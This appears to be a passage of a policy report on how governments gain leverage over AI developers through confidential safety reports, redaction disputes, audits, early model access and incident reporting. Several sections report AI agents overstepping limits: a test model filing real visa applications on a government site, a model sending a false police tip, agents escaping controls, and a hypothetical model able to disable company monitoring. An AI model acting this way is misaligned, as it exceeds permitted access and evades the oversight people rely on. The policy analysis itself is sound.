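The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this clause can protect trade secrets, because a secret loses its value as property once the government publishes it.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. Congress changed the rules on publishing such data twice, so the Court's answer depended on when the company had handed it over:

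- For data submitted before October 1972, the government had promised nothing, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy and no claim.
- Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law let companies mark material as a trade secret and promised not to publish it. Publishing that data could be a taking.
- After September 1978, the law said openly that the agency could publish health and safety data. A company that submitted its data anyway had accepted this as the price of a licence to sell.

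The Court let the pesticide law stand, lifted a lower court's order against it, and told Monsanto to seek compensation instead, although Hattingh describes the ruling as striking down part of the law. A takings claim against a federal AI disclosure law may likewise win a developer compensation rather than continued secrecy, though the government could owe an enormous amount for a leading developer's best secrets.

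Tobacco companies won more in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A Massachusetts law required them to list the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish the lists if that could reduce risks to public health. The state had never promised secrecy, but the federal appeals court for New England found that the companies reasonably expected it, and blocked the law. Hattingh explains that the court inferred this expectation from a long American tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their recipes secret.

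A legislature can try to avoid the problem by offering something in return for publication, as the pesticide law did after 1978. The Supreme Court limited this approach in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). It held that permission to sell ordinary produce, such as raisins, is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A state would presumably argue that a frontier model that might help someone build a weapon is more like a pesticide. That argument would be much weaker for a model without such a capability.

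#### Promises that the state laws are already making

Hattingh fears that the current laws will make a stronger one harder to pass. If developers can redact any trade secret for years, whatever the danger to the public, they can later say they invested expecting to keep that protection. A public-interest exception would be easier to defend if it had been in the law from the start.

*Monsanto* suggests that confidential reports are a bigger problem than redacted publications. California and Illinois exempt these reports from their public records laws, so a developer that files one can argue that the state promised it confidentiality, much as the pesticide law did between 1972 and 1978. The state could change the rule for future reports, but it might have to pay for any trade secrets it published from old ones. The longer a state relies on confidential reporting, the more information it holds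 that it might have to pay to publish, even if a later legislature decides that giving officials exclusive access was a mistake.

### When publication compels speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertising. Under that test, the government may require a business to state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Other compelled speech faces stricter tests, and few laws pass the strictest, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

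Hattingh thinks compelled speech is less of an obstacle than takings if a law requires only factual, non-ideological disclosures reasonably related to safety. That may be somewhat optimistic in California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against a California law requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court saw this as forcing companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

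A court could raise the same objection to an AI law. "The model answered 62 percent of the questions correctly" is a fact, but experts disagree sharply about whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, so requiring a developer's opinion on that is closer to what the court objected to. A publication duty is more likely to survive if it covers test results and descriptions of safeguards rather than the developer's view of the danger.

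The most direct test so far is a lawsuit over AB 2013, a California law that has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026. Unlike SB 53, it has no exemption for trade secrets. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued days before the law took effect, arguing that the law takes property and compels speech. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The judge accepted that details of a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had not alleged that its datasets, or its ways of cleaning them, differed from those of its competitors.

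That was a preliminary ruling by one judge and binds no other court, but it suggests that a developer can't defeat a disclosure duty just by saying that its secrets are valuable. The developer would also have to explain what is special about them, even if it would rather not discuss them.

### Do courts prefer confidential reports?

Takings law treats publication and confidential reporting differently. Publication destroys a trade secret, while confidential reporting to an agency preserves most of the secret's value. A legislature that wants sensitive commercial information without paying compensation therefore has a good reason to choose confidential reporting.

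The answer is less clear for compelled speech. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment firm's challenge to a requirement to report its holdings to the financial regulator. The court ruled this way partly because the firm had to disclose the holdings only to the regulator, not to the public.

Other courts have given confidentiality less weight. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to disclose their major donors confidentially to the state attorney general. That case concerned freedom of association, which is not at stake when a developer reports a test result. But in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a duty much closer to those in the AI laws. A California law required online businesses to assess whether their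 services could expose children to harmful material and to give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The state would have kept the assessments confidential, but the court still applied the strictest constitutional test because the law required businesses to give opinions on a contested question.

By that reasoning, a duty to assess catastrophic risk might be as vulnerable to constitutional challenge when the assessments stay confidential as when they are published. Legislators therefore have a constitutional reason to choose confidential reporting mainly when they want trade secrets. They have little constitutional reason to keep plain facts confidential if no rival could use them, such as whether an incident happened.

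### A public-interest exception and a way to contest redactions

Hattingh proposes two changes to the state laws. The first would bar developers from using trade secrecy to redact information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact the same information on other grounds, such as public safety. There are precedents in California, which exempts certain health and safety data from trade secrecy, and in Pennsylvania, which can require disclosures about oil storage tanks even when they contain trade secrets.

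Under the second change, the developer would send its proposed redactions to the attorney general with a justification. If the attorney general disagreed, the developer could defend its claim or suggest another way of informing the public, and would then publish the revised document. An independent body could review the redactions instead.

California has similar procedures in other industries. When an oil refinery sues to stop the release of information that it calls a trade secret, California's *Labor Code section 7873* requires the court to let the person who requested the information join the case. Companies can win such disputes if they justify their redactions thoroughly. *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information*, a law firm's account of a case about the driverless-car company Waymo, describes how a California court accepted Waymo's redactions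 in papers held by a state agency. Waymo had explained in detailed sworn statements why each was necessary.

#### The developers' case

Developers have reasonable arguments against both changes. A company that loses a dispute and later turns out to have been right cannot make its published secret confidential again. Foreign competitors can read whatever an American state makes developers publish, but the state can't make those competitors publish anything. A standard such as "reasonably informed" is also vague, and a developer might respond by investing less in new tests or writing less down.

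Anthropic also defends its redactions on safety grounds. According to Brinsa, co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument is consistent with Anthropic's call for the whole industry to slow down, but it also suits the company's commercial interests, since it would want to keep the same details from rivals anyway.

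Hattingh answers the objection about burden by noting that developers would still choose their own wording. Unless someone contested a redaction, the exception would apply only if the developer itself concluded that a secret was indispensable to the public, that no other wording would do, and that it had no other ground for redacting. The change is therefore modest, perhaps too modest. In METR's assessment, the exception would seem to cover the evidence about bottlenecks, which is central to judging how fast the risk is growing. But Anthropic could reply that publishing this evidence would endanger the public by accelerating its rivals, and the exception would still allow redaction on that ground. In the most important cases, the dispute would probably just move from trade secrecy to public safety.

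#### What the reviewer learns

Whoever reviews a redaction has to read the redacted passage. If the attorney general reviews it, the state obtains the information withheld from the public, which the developer has marked as the most sensitive part of the document. In the earlier formula, each redacted item becomes one that the government holds, and x is close to 1 while the redaction stands. The attorney general could also choose which redactions to challenge, and could be lenient with a company that was helpful in other ways.

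Governments can also expose confidential information by accident. In the charity case, the challengers found that the California attorney general's office had mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 confidential donor forms online. A developer may therefore be nervous about handing over its secrets even if it doesn't suspect anyone of blackmail.

Legislators could limit the state's advantage by having a judge or an independent body read the disputed passages in private and tell the attorney general only whether a redaction is justified. They could also require a review of every redaction, so that no official chooses which ones to check, and forbid the reviewer from sharing the text. The refinery law, by contrast, lets agencies exchange trade secrets that are relevant and reasonably necessary to their work. Under an AI law with the same provision, a passage that a developer submitted only to defend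 a redaction could end up with an agency that wanted something else from the company.

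## Sharing confidential information with more people without publishing it

When a report is too dangerous or too valuable to publish, a law can require that it be shared with several parties, each of which must keep it confidential. The public still doesn't see the report, but no government office is the only outsider with a copy. We call this arrangement plural confidential access.

Sharing confidential information with more people weakens an official's position because the official can't threaten to reveal it to people who already know. Those people could also notice if the official misuses it. If an agency drops its questions about a model a week after the developer drops a lawsuit against the state, a committee with the same report can ask why, in a closed session if necessary. In the earlier formula, x falls because there are fewer people left to tell, and q falls because an official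 who misuses the report is more likely to be caught. But customers and investors still don't know, so an official can still threaten to tell them.

Sharing confidential information with more people does little good unless the recipients are well chosen. Kolt and colleagues want any government body that receives reports to have good information security, technical competence, the authority and resources to act, and independence. To restrain an official, a recipient must above all be independent of that official. It must also understand the material well enough to notice when someone exaggerates it. Kolt and colleagues do not list freedom to object, but a recipient needs that too. It could object in private to a court, an inspector or a legislative committee.

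### Outside auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord asks for four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

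- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord set no dates, but the administration published some on December 3, after the companies met the White House's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to hire its external auditor by December 31, 2026. The companies have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place, so an auditor hired on time may have little to audit against for the first month. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

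All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The auditors will presumably learn a great deal, but they will report to the company's own board and can't tell anyone outside the company what they learn unless it gives them permission.

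Illinois is the only state that legally requires audits of AI developers, and the requirement begins in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and from tying payment to the result. The developer may require the auditor to read unredacted documents on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor must judge whether the developer followed the law and its own framework and whether its internal controls are sound, but does not have to decide whether the model is safe.

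A proposed successor to New York's law would go further by requiring independent audits from state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Licensing could make auditors less dependent on the companies, but it would also make them depend on the state, which is a problem if part of their job is to object when the state misbehaves.

### Legislatures and other states

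California's emergency office and attorney general can choose whether to send incident reports to the legislature, which gives them something to trade. The legislature automatically receives only the anonymised annual report, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If incident reports were also sent automatically, the two offices would no longer have that choice.

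Illinois already requires developers to send each incident report to both the emergency agency and the attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor, so at least two government offices should have every report. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use go only to the agency.

New York has the widest power to pass information on. The Assembly text of its amendments, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires large developers to send quarterly internal-use summaries to an office within the Department of Financial Services. The office may send these summaries and incident reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, while California and Illinois allow this only for incident reports. The New York office must also consider sending both to the state's attorney general, who is elected separately too. The attorney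 general announced an AI enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

From 2028, New York's anonymised annual report will go to the leaders of both parties in each house of the legislature and to senior members of two committees. Opposition leaders are promising recipients because they have a political reason to object if the governor's appointees abuse a report, but an anonymised summary will give them little basis for an objection.

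Other states could receive more of the confidential information. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential AI safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is a natural place to start because its AI office belongs to a financial regulator and has broad permission to share the reports. Agencies in other states would have the independence that matters here, because they don't answer to New York's governor. But they might not understand the reports, since a state banking department has little reason to employ anyone who can assess a frontier model.

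Federal rules could later reduce the number of government bodies that hold incident reports. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California, Illinois and New York all let developers meet some state duties by complying with equivalent federal standards. In California and Illinois, the federal standard doesn't have to provide for any report to the state, so if Congress creates a federal reporting system, a federal agency could become the only government body with an incident report. New York would still require developers to send the state a copy at the same time.

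### Foreign authorities

Arnold and Llerena want the United States and its close allies to exchange selected information about AI security incidents. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act already lets European authorities share such information abroad under confidentiality agreements, but Arnold and Llerena describe the exchange as a system that governments still have to build and fund. They also see Britain's AI Security Institute as a source of trusted expertise for American policymakers.

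The institute is probably the most technically capable holder of the confidential information outside the United States. It tests frontier models itself, so it can check what a developer or an American official says against its own results. It also isn't a regulator, which limits what it could demand from a company in return for silence.

Foreign holders of confidential information may still be reluctant to speak out. In the cryptography case, Britain's cyber agency confirmed the discovery but left the question of secrecy to the NSA. An agency that wants to keep receiving American intelligence has a strong reason not to accuse an American official of misusing a secret.

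### Employees

A developer's staff know some of its secrets before any government does. The Illinois act protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not prevent them from telling the emergency agency, the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company, and may not punish them for doing so. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing.

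According to the text on Counsel Stack, California officials may share protected employees' reports in the same way as incident reports. The Assembly text of New York's amendments has no whistleblower section.

These channels make it harder for a company and an official to hide a problem together. If the emergency agency agrees to keep quiet, a safety researcher can still go to the attorney general, so the agency's promise is worth less to the company. The channels help less against an official who makes an improper demand, because executives would probably hear it and researchers would not. Even if a researcher found out, the Illinois section might not protect them, because it covers dangers and violations of the act, and a governor's request for a political favour may be neither. The section also doesn't protect employees who go to a newspaper or a legislator.

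### Following one report

Suppose a developer's confidential summary reveals that an unreleased model can switch off the company's monitoring. The developer fears how its investors would react, and the governor's staff want the company to drop a lawsuit against the state.

At first, only one office has the summary, and one of its officials mentions it during a meeting about the lawsuit. No other outsider can tell that the two subjects are connected, and the developer can't complain publicly without revealing the secret.

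The office then copies the summary to two other agencies whose heads the governor appoints. This hardly helps the developer. Staff at those agencies could notice the pressure, but they would have to complain about the governor, who can dismiss their boss. More people could also now leak the summary or make demands of their own.

Finally, the summary goes to an auditor, a foreign testing institute, and a bipartisan legislative committee. The auditor can correct an official who exaggerates the problem, if the company permits it. The institute can judge how serious the problem is. The committee probably offers the most protection, because it can summon the official and ask how the summary relates to a lawsuit.

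The earlier formula can show when this is worth doing. In an example with invented numbers, the loss to the developer (h) is 100, all of it from investors. Investors are not among the recipients, so x stays at 1. The chance that the official uses the summary after a refusal (q) is 0.3 while only the governor's appointees hold it, and 0.1 once outsiders can object. Each holder also has a 2 percent chance of leaking the summary by accident.

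| Who holds the summary | Information term | Chance of a leak | Expected loss from leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One office | 30 | 2% | 2 | 32 |
| Three bodies under the governor | 30 | 5.9% | 5.9 | 35.9 |
| The same three, an auditor, a legislative committee and a foreign institute | 10 | 11.4% | 11.4 | 21.4 |

The developer is worse off with three dependent holders than with one, and best off with all six. If the government's legal powers and contracts are worth 70, as before, the expected loss from refusing falls from 100 to 80. The developer can therefore refuse demands that would mean a loss of between 80 and 100, which it would previously have met. Leaks don't affect this calculation because they can happen whether or not the developer complies.

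Sharing protects a developer mainly from demands that an official would be embarrassed to defend in front of the others who hold the information. If the official asked the company to keep the model switched off until the monitoring worked, all three outsiders would probably approve, and q might not fall at all. Protection limited in this way seems good for the public, even if the developer would like more. The protection fails if most of the committee wants the lawsuit dropped as much as the governor does and the minority has no way to object.

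### The risks of adding holders

**Leaks.** Each new holder is another target for spies and another person or organization that could leak the information by accident, such as in a careless email. In the example, six holders stop being better than one for the developer once each holder's risk of a leak reaches nearly 5 percent. If the information is a method of making a weapon, a leak would mostly harm the public, so even a much smaller risk could be too high. Kolt and colleagues warn that criminals might intercept reports and that the intended recipients might misuse them.

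One suggestion is to give information about dangerous capabilities to only some government bodies, for example sending cyber matters to a cybersecurity agency and biological ones to a biosecurity agency. This is sensible for security, but it could make each agency the only one holding the information in its field. A better compromise may be to let other bodies read a report on the developer's premises, as Illinois allows for auditors, or to give them a short notice of the report's existence and general subject. A committee with only the notice could still ask why an agency had done nothing, and would have very little to leak.

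**Auditors depend on the companies they audit.** Illinois bans making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's results, but the developer still chooses the auditor each year and can switch to another. Unpaid auditors can still depend on the company. METR took no money from Anthropic but acknowledged that it might lose future access if it was critical. This dependence is a serious problem if the auditor's job is to expose an unsafe model. It matters less for preventing officials from misusing information, because an auditor who wants to please the company has good reason to object when an official mistreats the company. A company that feels threatened can also release its auditor from confidentiality. If the public wants protection from both the company and the state, some of those holding the information must be people whom neither pays or appoints.

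**Restrictions on sharing.** Agencies in California and Illinois can't share the internal-use summaries that developers send them, although Arnold and Llerena think these summaries may be among the likeliest sources of information relevant to national security. Legislatures could adopt New York's broader wording, preferably requiring agencies to send copies automatically rather than at their discretion. The limits apply to agencies, not developers, so a company that fears one office could already send its own summary to a legislative committee or a foreign institute the same day, unless another law, such as the rules on classified information, forbids it. Few companies would like doing this, and their willingness would be a fair test of how much they worry about governments' leverage.

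Sharing confidential information with more governments could let each of them use it to make its own demands of a developer. A state attorney general who is suing the developer could use another state's report to strengthen the case. A foreign ministry might want the developer to build a data centre in its country, or might favour a local competitor.

The best argument for sharing a secret with ten holders instead of one is that none of them can promise that the other nine will keep quiet, so a developer has less reason to make concessions to one government in return for its silence. Sharing does not weaken a threat to leak, however, because any one of the ten can still carry it out alone. Sharing is therefore safest with bodies that have expertise and a way to object but want little else from the developer. Technical institutes and auditors fit this description better than attorneys general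 or trade ministries, but they also have the least power to make anyone listen.

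## Early access, classified testing and security clearances

Two parties can end up with the same information and still be unequal because one of them had it first. For example, an investor who hears about a takeover on Monday can buy shares before the announcement on Tuesday and keep the profit even after everyone else knows.

A government with a month's early access to a new model can use it to find security holes in its own networks or a rival's, warn companies of its choosing, and ask the developer for changes before the launch date is set. Later publication can't undo any of this. The three state laws don't cover this period, because they require a company to publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model.

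Only some of these advantages give a government informational leverage. A government that uses an unreleased model to protect a power grid wins no concession from the developer by doing so, but it might win one by offering to keep a newly found flaw from the developer's customers until after the launch.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The main federal arrangement for early access is an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. According to the text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies had 60 days to set up the following process:

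1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity) develop a classified benchmark, which measures how capable AI models are at cyber operations. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".
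3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on would be covered.
4. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". This access comes with requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and how the government may use the model.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners then get early access too, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

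Under the order, none of this may be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, developers still decide when to release a model, and the government has no veto.

The 30 days run up to the model's release to trusted partners, though news reports such as Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* often describe them as a preview before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before everyone else. If they had it for six weeks, the government could be more than ten weeks ahead of the public.

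The length of the window was the most contested part of the order. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump rejected that draft hours before the planned signing. Breaking Defense reported that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because it let companies take part without delaying their releases. If Sacks is right, participation takes a developer little time, but it may still require giving up some secrecy.

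#### How voluntary is it?

Developers can't refuse the label, even though handing over a model is voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that the NSA makes its decision "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

The order attaches no penalty to the label, so Koopman's complaint matters mainly if a penalty comes from elsewhere. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become expected practice, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. WilmerHale thinks the order's provisions may well appear in government contracts and security guidance over time. The prediction is plausible, even though both law firms have an interest in advising nervous clients.

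A developer may also learn less from its test than a bank learns from the Federal Reserve's. Banks learned their results even when the Fed kept its models secret, but under the order, the NSA could assess an AI model and tell its developer nothing. A law requiring developers to disclose their results couldn't fix this, because the developer wouldn't have a result to disclose.

### From published tests to classified ones

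Government testing of unreleased models began before the order. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and they published reports on both within weeks of the launches. In May 2026 several companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

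Those 2024 tests gave officials early access to the findings, but not lasting exclusive access. The order adds classified evaluation by national security agencies, which WilmerHale notes was not part of the Commerce Department's arrangements. The department's testing centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it shares the testing under the order with the NSA, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

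Outsiders have learned little about how the new process works. The benchmark was due on August 1 and appeared to be late. The White House later said the framework had been finished on time, but didn't disclose its contents or who had reviewed it, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). WilmerHale expected the criteria for a covered model to be a focus of rulemaking and discussion with industry. Ropes & Gray predicted that classification would keep the criteria out of the usual public comment process, and so far its prediction looks more accurate.

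*Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported in July that technology companies and policy groups were worried about a lack of transparency from the government, and that civilian and intelligence agencies didn't seem to be coordinating. Arguments about disclosure usually assume that companies are the ones withholding information.

The secrecy matters for leverage because the window has a maximum length but no minimum. Officials could finish with one company's model in three days and keep a competitor waiting for the full 30, and nobody outside would be able to compare the two reviews. Once each model was on sale, the government could publish the dates it received and finished with it without revealing anything about how to attack a computer.

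It is also somewhat unclear who sees the results first. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story based on unnamed sources, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Kolt and colleagues wanted reports to go to an independent, impartial agency. Informal reporting to political staff makes that independence and impartiality harder to guarantee, although the White House would have legitimate reasons to want the information quickly if it were coordinating its response to a dangerous model.

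Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary early-access arrangement with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker. Developers would then have less reason to fear informal pressure to take part, because the law would require everyone to. But the government would get the information early and have the legal power to punish companies that withheld it.

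### The White House task force and its reporting system

The order covers models before release, and a separate federal effort that is still being set up covers what happens when they misbehave. In October 2026 Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, who is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

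Its first action followed a disclosure by Anthropic. A model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

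The task force responded by telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The four leaders warned that delayed notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They didn't need a reporting statute to make companies listen, because the government has many other ways to put pressure on a developer.

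On October 15 the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, or until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

#### What the system would collect

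Michael is building the reporting system, which is meant to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. By November 12 Michael was describing progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

The best guide to what the reports might contain is a set of voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the day after the October meeting. As Hoefer explains, the guidance defines two kinds of event during the training and testing of AI agents:

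- In a *control incident*, an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and in doing so undermines the rules or safeguards that keep it to its task or under human supervision. The event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if the main cause was an attacker who directed the agent's actions.
- A *control near-miss* is an event that falls short of an incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

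The guidance sets up channels for sharing information about both with the three agencies. It also advises developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and write an after-action report.

This is far broader than the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. The Hugging Face breach may not have met the state definition, but it would be hard to deny that it was a control incident. If companies follow the guidance, federal agencies could regularly receive reports of events that never reach the news, and the government's informational advantage would be much larger than under the state laws.

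Developers currently have most of the early information about their systems. The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of escapes by AI agents weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had found out. In one Anthropic case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the department in early October. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have shortened the two months before detection.

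#### Would anything be published?

The administration does not appear to have said whether the public would see any of these reports. Hoefer thinks a collection of them would help testers, insurers, courts and standards organisations, but most of these groups would need some form of access. Hoefer also points out that the most useful reports are the most sensitive, because a candid account of what engineers knew and which safeguards failed could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps prevent the next accident.

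A bill in Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran's HR 9477, would resolve this in favour of secrecy. It would exempt developers' reports from public disclosure, according to PolicyRisk. The government could share the reports with other agencies to stop threats, but if a developer created material only to prepare a report, the government could not use that material against the developer in court. This would protect developers from an official who wanted to penalise them for what they had admitted. It would protect them less from an official who hinted at telling investors, because the reports would still be secret.

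The task force has preferred to encourage reporting with leniency. It urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). The recommendation seems aimed mostly at the victims of AI-driven attacks, such as banks and utilities, rather than developers whose models cause them. If agencies extended it to developers, an official would have to decide which reports were made in good faith, and companies would have a reason to stay on good terms with that official.

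### Reporting software flaws to governments first

People in software security have been having this argument for longer. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a system, and it is most valuable before the software's maker fixes it. If a fix takes 60 days and the maker has to tell the government on day two, the government has 58 days to protect its own systems or attack someone else's.

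Since September 2021, China has required companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The same rules restrict researchers from publishing details before a fix is available and from sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the reports in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They found that the ministry shares them with China's national cyber emergency centre, which gives access to partners including a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft had argued in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of unknown flaws probably reflected the first full year of the reporting rule.

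The evidence that the security services have access is stronger than the evidence of how they used it. Chinese hacking groups were already improving, so a rise in attacks after the new rule doesn't prove that the rule caused it. Still, an intelligence agency that regularly received lists of unfixed flaws would probably use them.

The ministry also suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the government about a very serious flaw in Log4j, free software used all over the internet. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had found the flaw in late 2021 and reported it first to the foundation that maintains Log4j, which is normal practice among researchers.

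The reporting duties in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act have applied since September 11, 2026. Makers of software and connected devices must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability or that a severe security incident has occurred. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report on a vulnerability within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other affected countries.

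More than 50 security experts objected to an earlier version in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that dozens of government agencies would have a real-time list of software with unfixed flaws, which intelligence services might be tempted to use and hackers would want to steal. They also feared researchers would be less willing to work with companies. They asked legislators to ban the use of reported flaws for surveillance or attack, and to count the reporting deadline from when a fix existed.

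Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but let the authorities delay forwarding a report when there are good security reasons. The European rule is also narrower than the Chinese one because it covers only flaws that somebody is already exploiting. The state is therefore never the only outsider that knows about a flaw, and companies must also warn affected users. After less than three months, there is little evidence to show whether the experts were right.

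The United States has a voluntary version. The June order directed agencies to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. By August, CISA had reduced the project, called Gold Eagle, to a service that sorts and deduplicates reports before they go to an existing platform. Faegre Drinker notes the familiar worry that a single platform holding details of unfixed flaws could become a target.

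| Arrangement | What the government gets | When | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order (voluntary) | Access to models that are strong at cyber operations | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Partners get the model next, then the public if the developer releases it |
| Planned federal incident reports | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures | "Immediately", according to the task force | Undecided, or at least unannounced |
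| China's 2021 rule | Newly discovered flaws in companies' products | Within 48 hours | Usually nothing until there is a fix |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws under attack and severe incidents | Early warning within 24 hours | Affected users get a warning; other authorities usually get the report |

None of these rules gives the government much leverage over the company that reports. A software maker with an unfixed flaw has some reason to fear a leak, but flaws are routine and most customers expect them. The Chinese state apparently gained the ability to attack other people. Immediate publication wouldn't have solved that problem, because it would have given criminals the same ability. The experts' proposal of a later deadline would have worked better, since it would have shortened the state's head start without informing attackers.

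AI incident reports could be split along these lines. A developer could immediately tell the government and the public that an agent had escaped its controls, but give officials the method of escape only after fixing the weakness, unless officials needed it sooner to protect somebody. This would work better for a flaw in a sandbox than for a flaw in the model itself, which may require retraining to fix, if anyone knows how to fix it.

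### The case for letting governments go first

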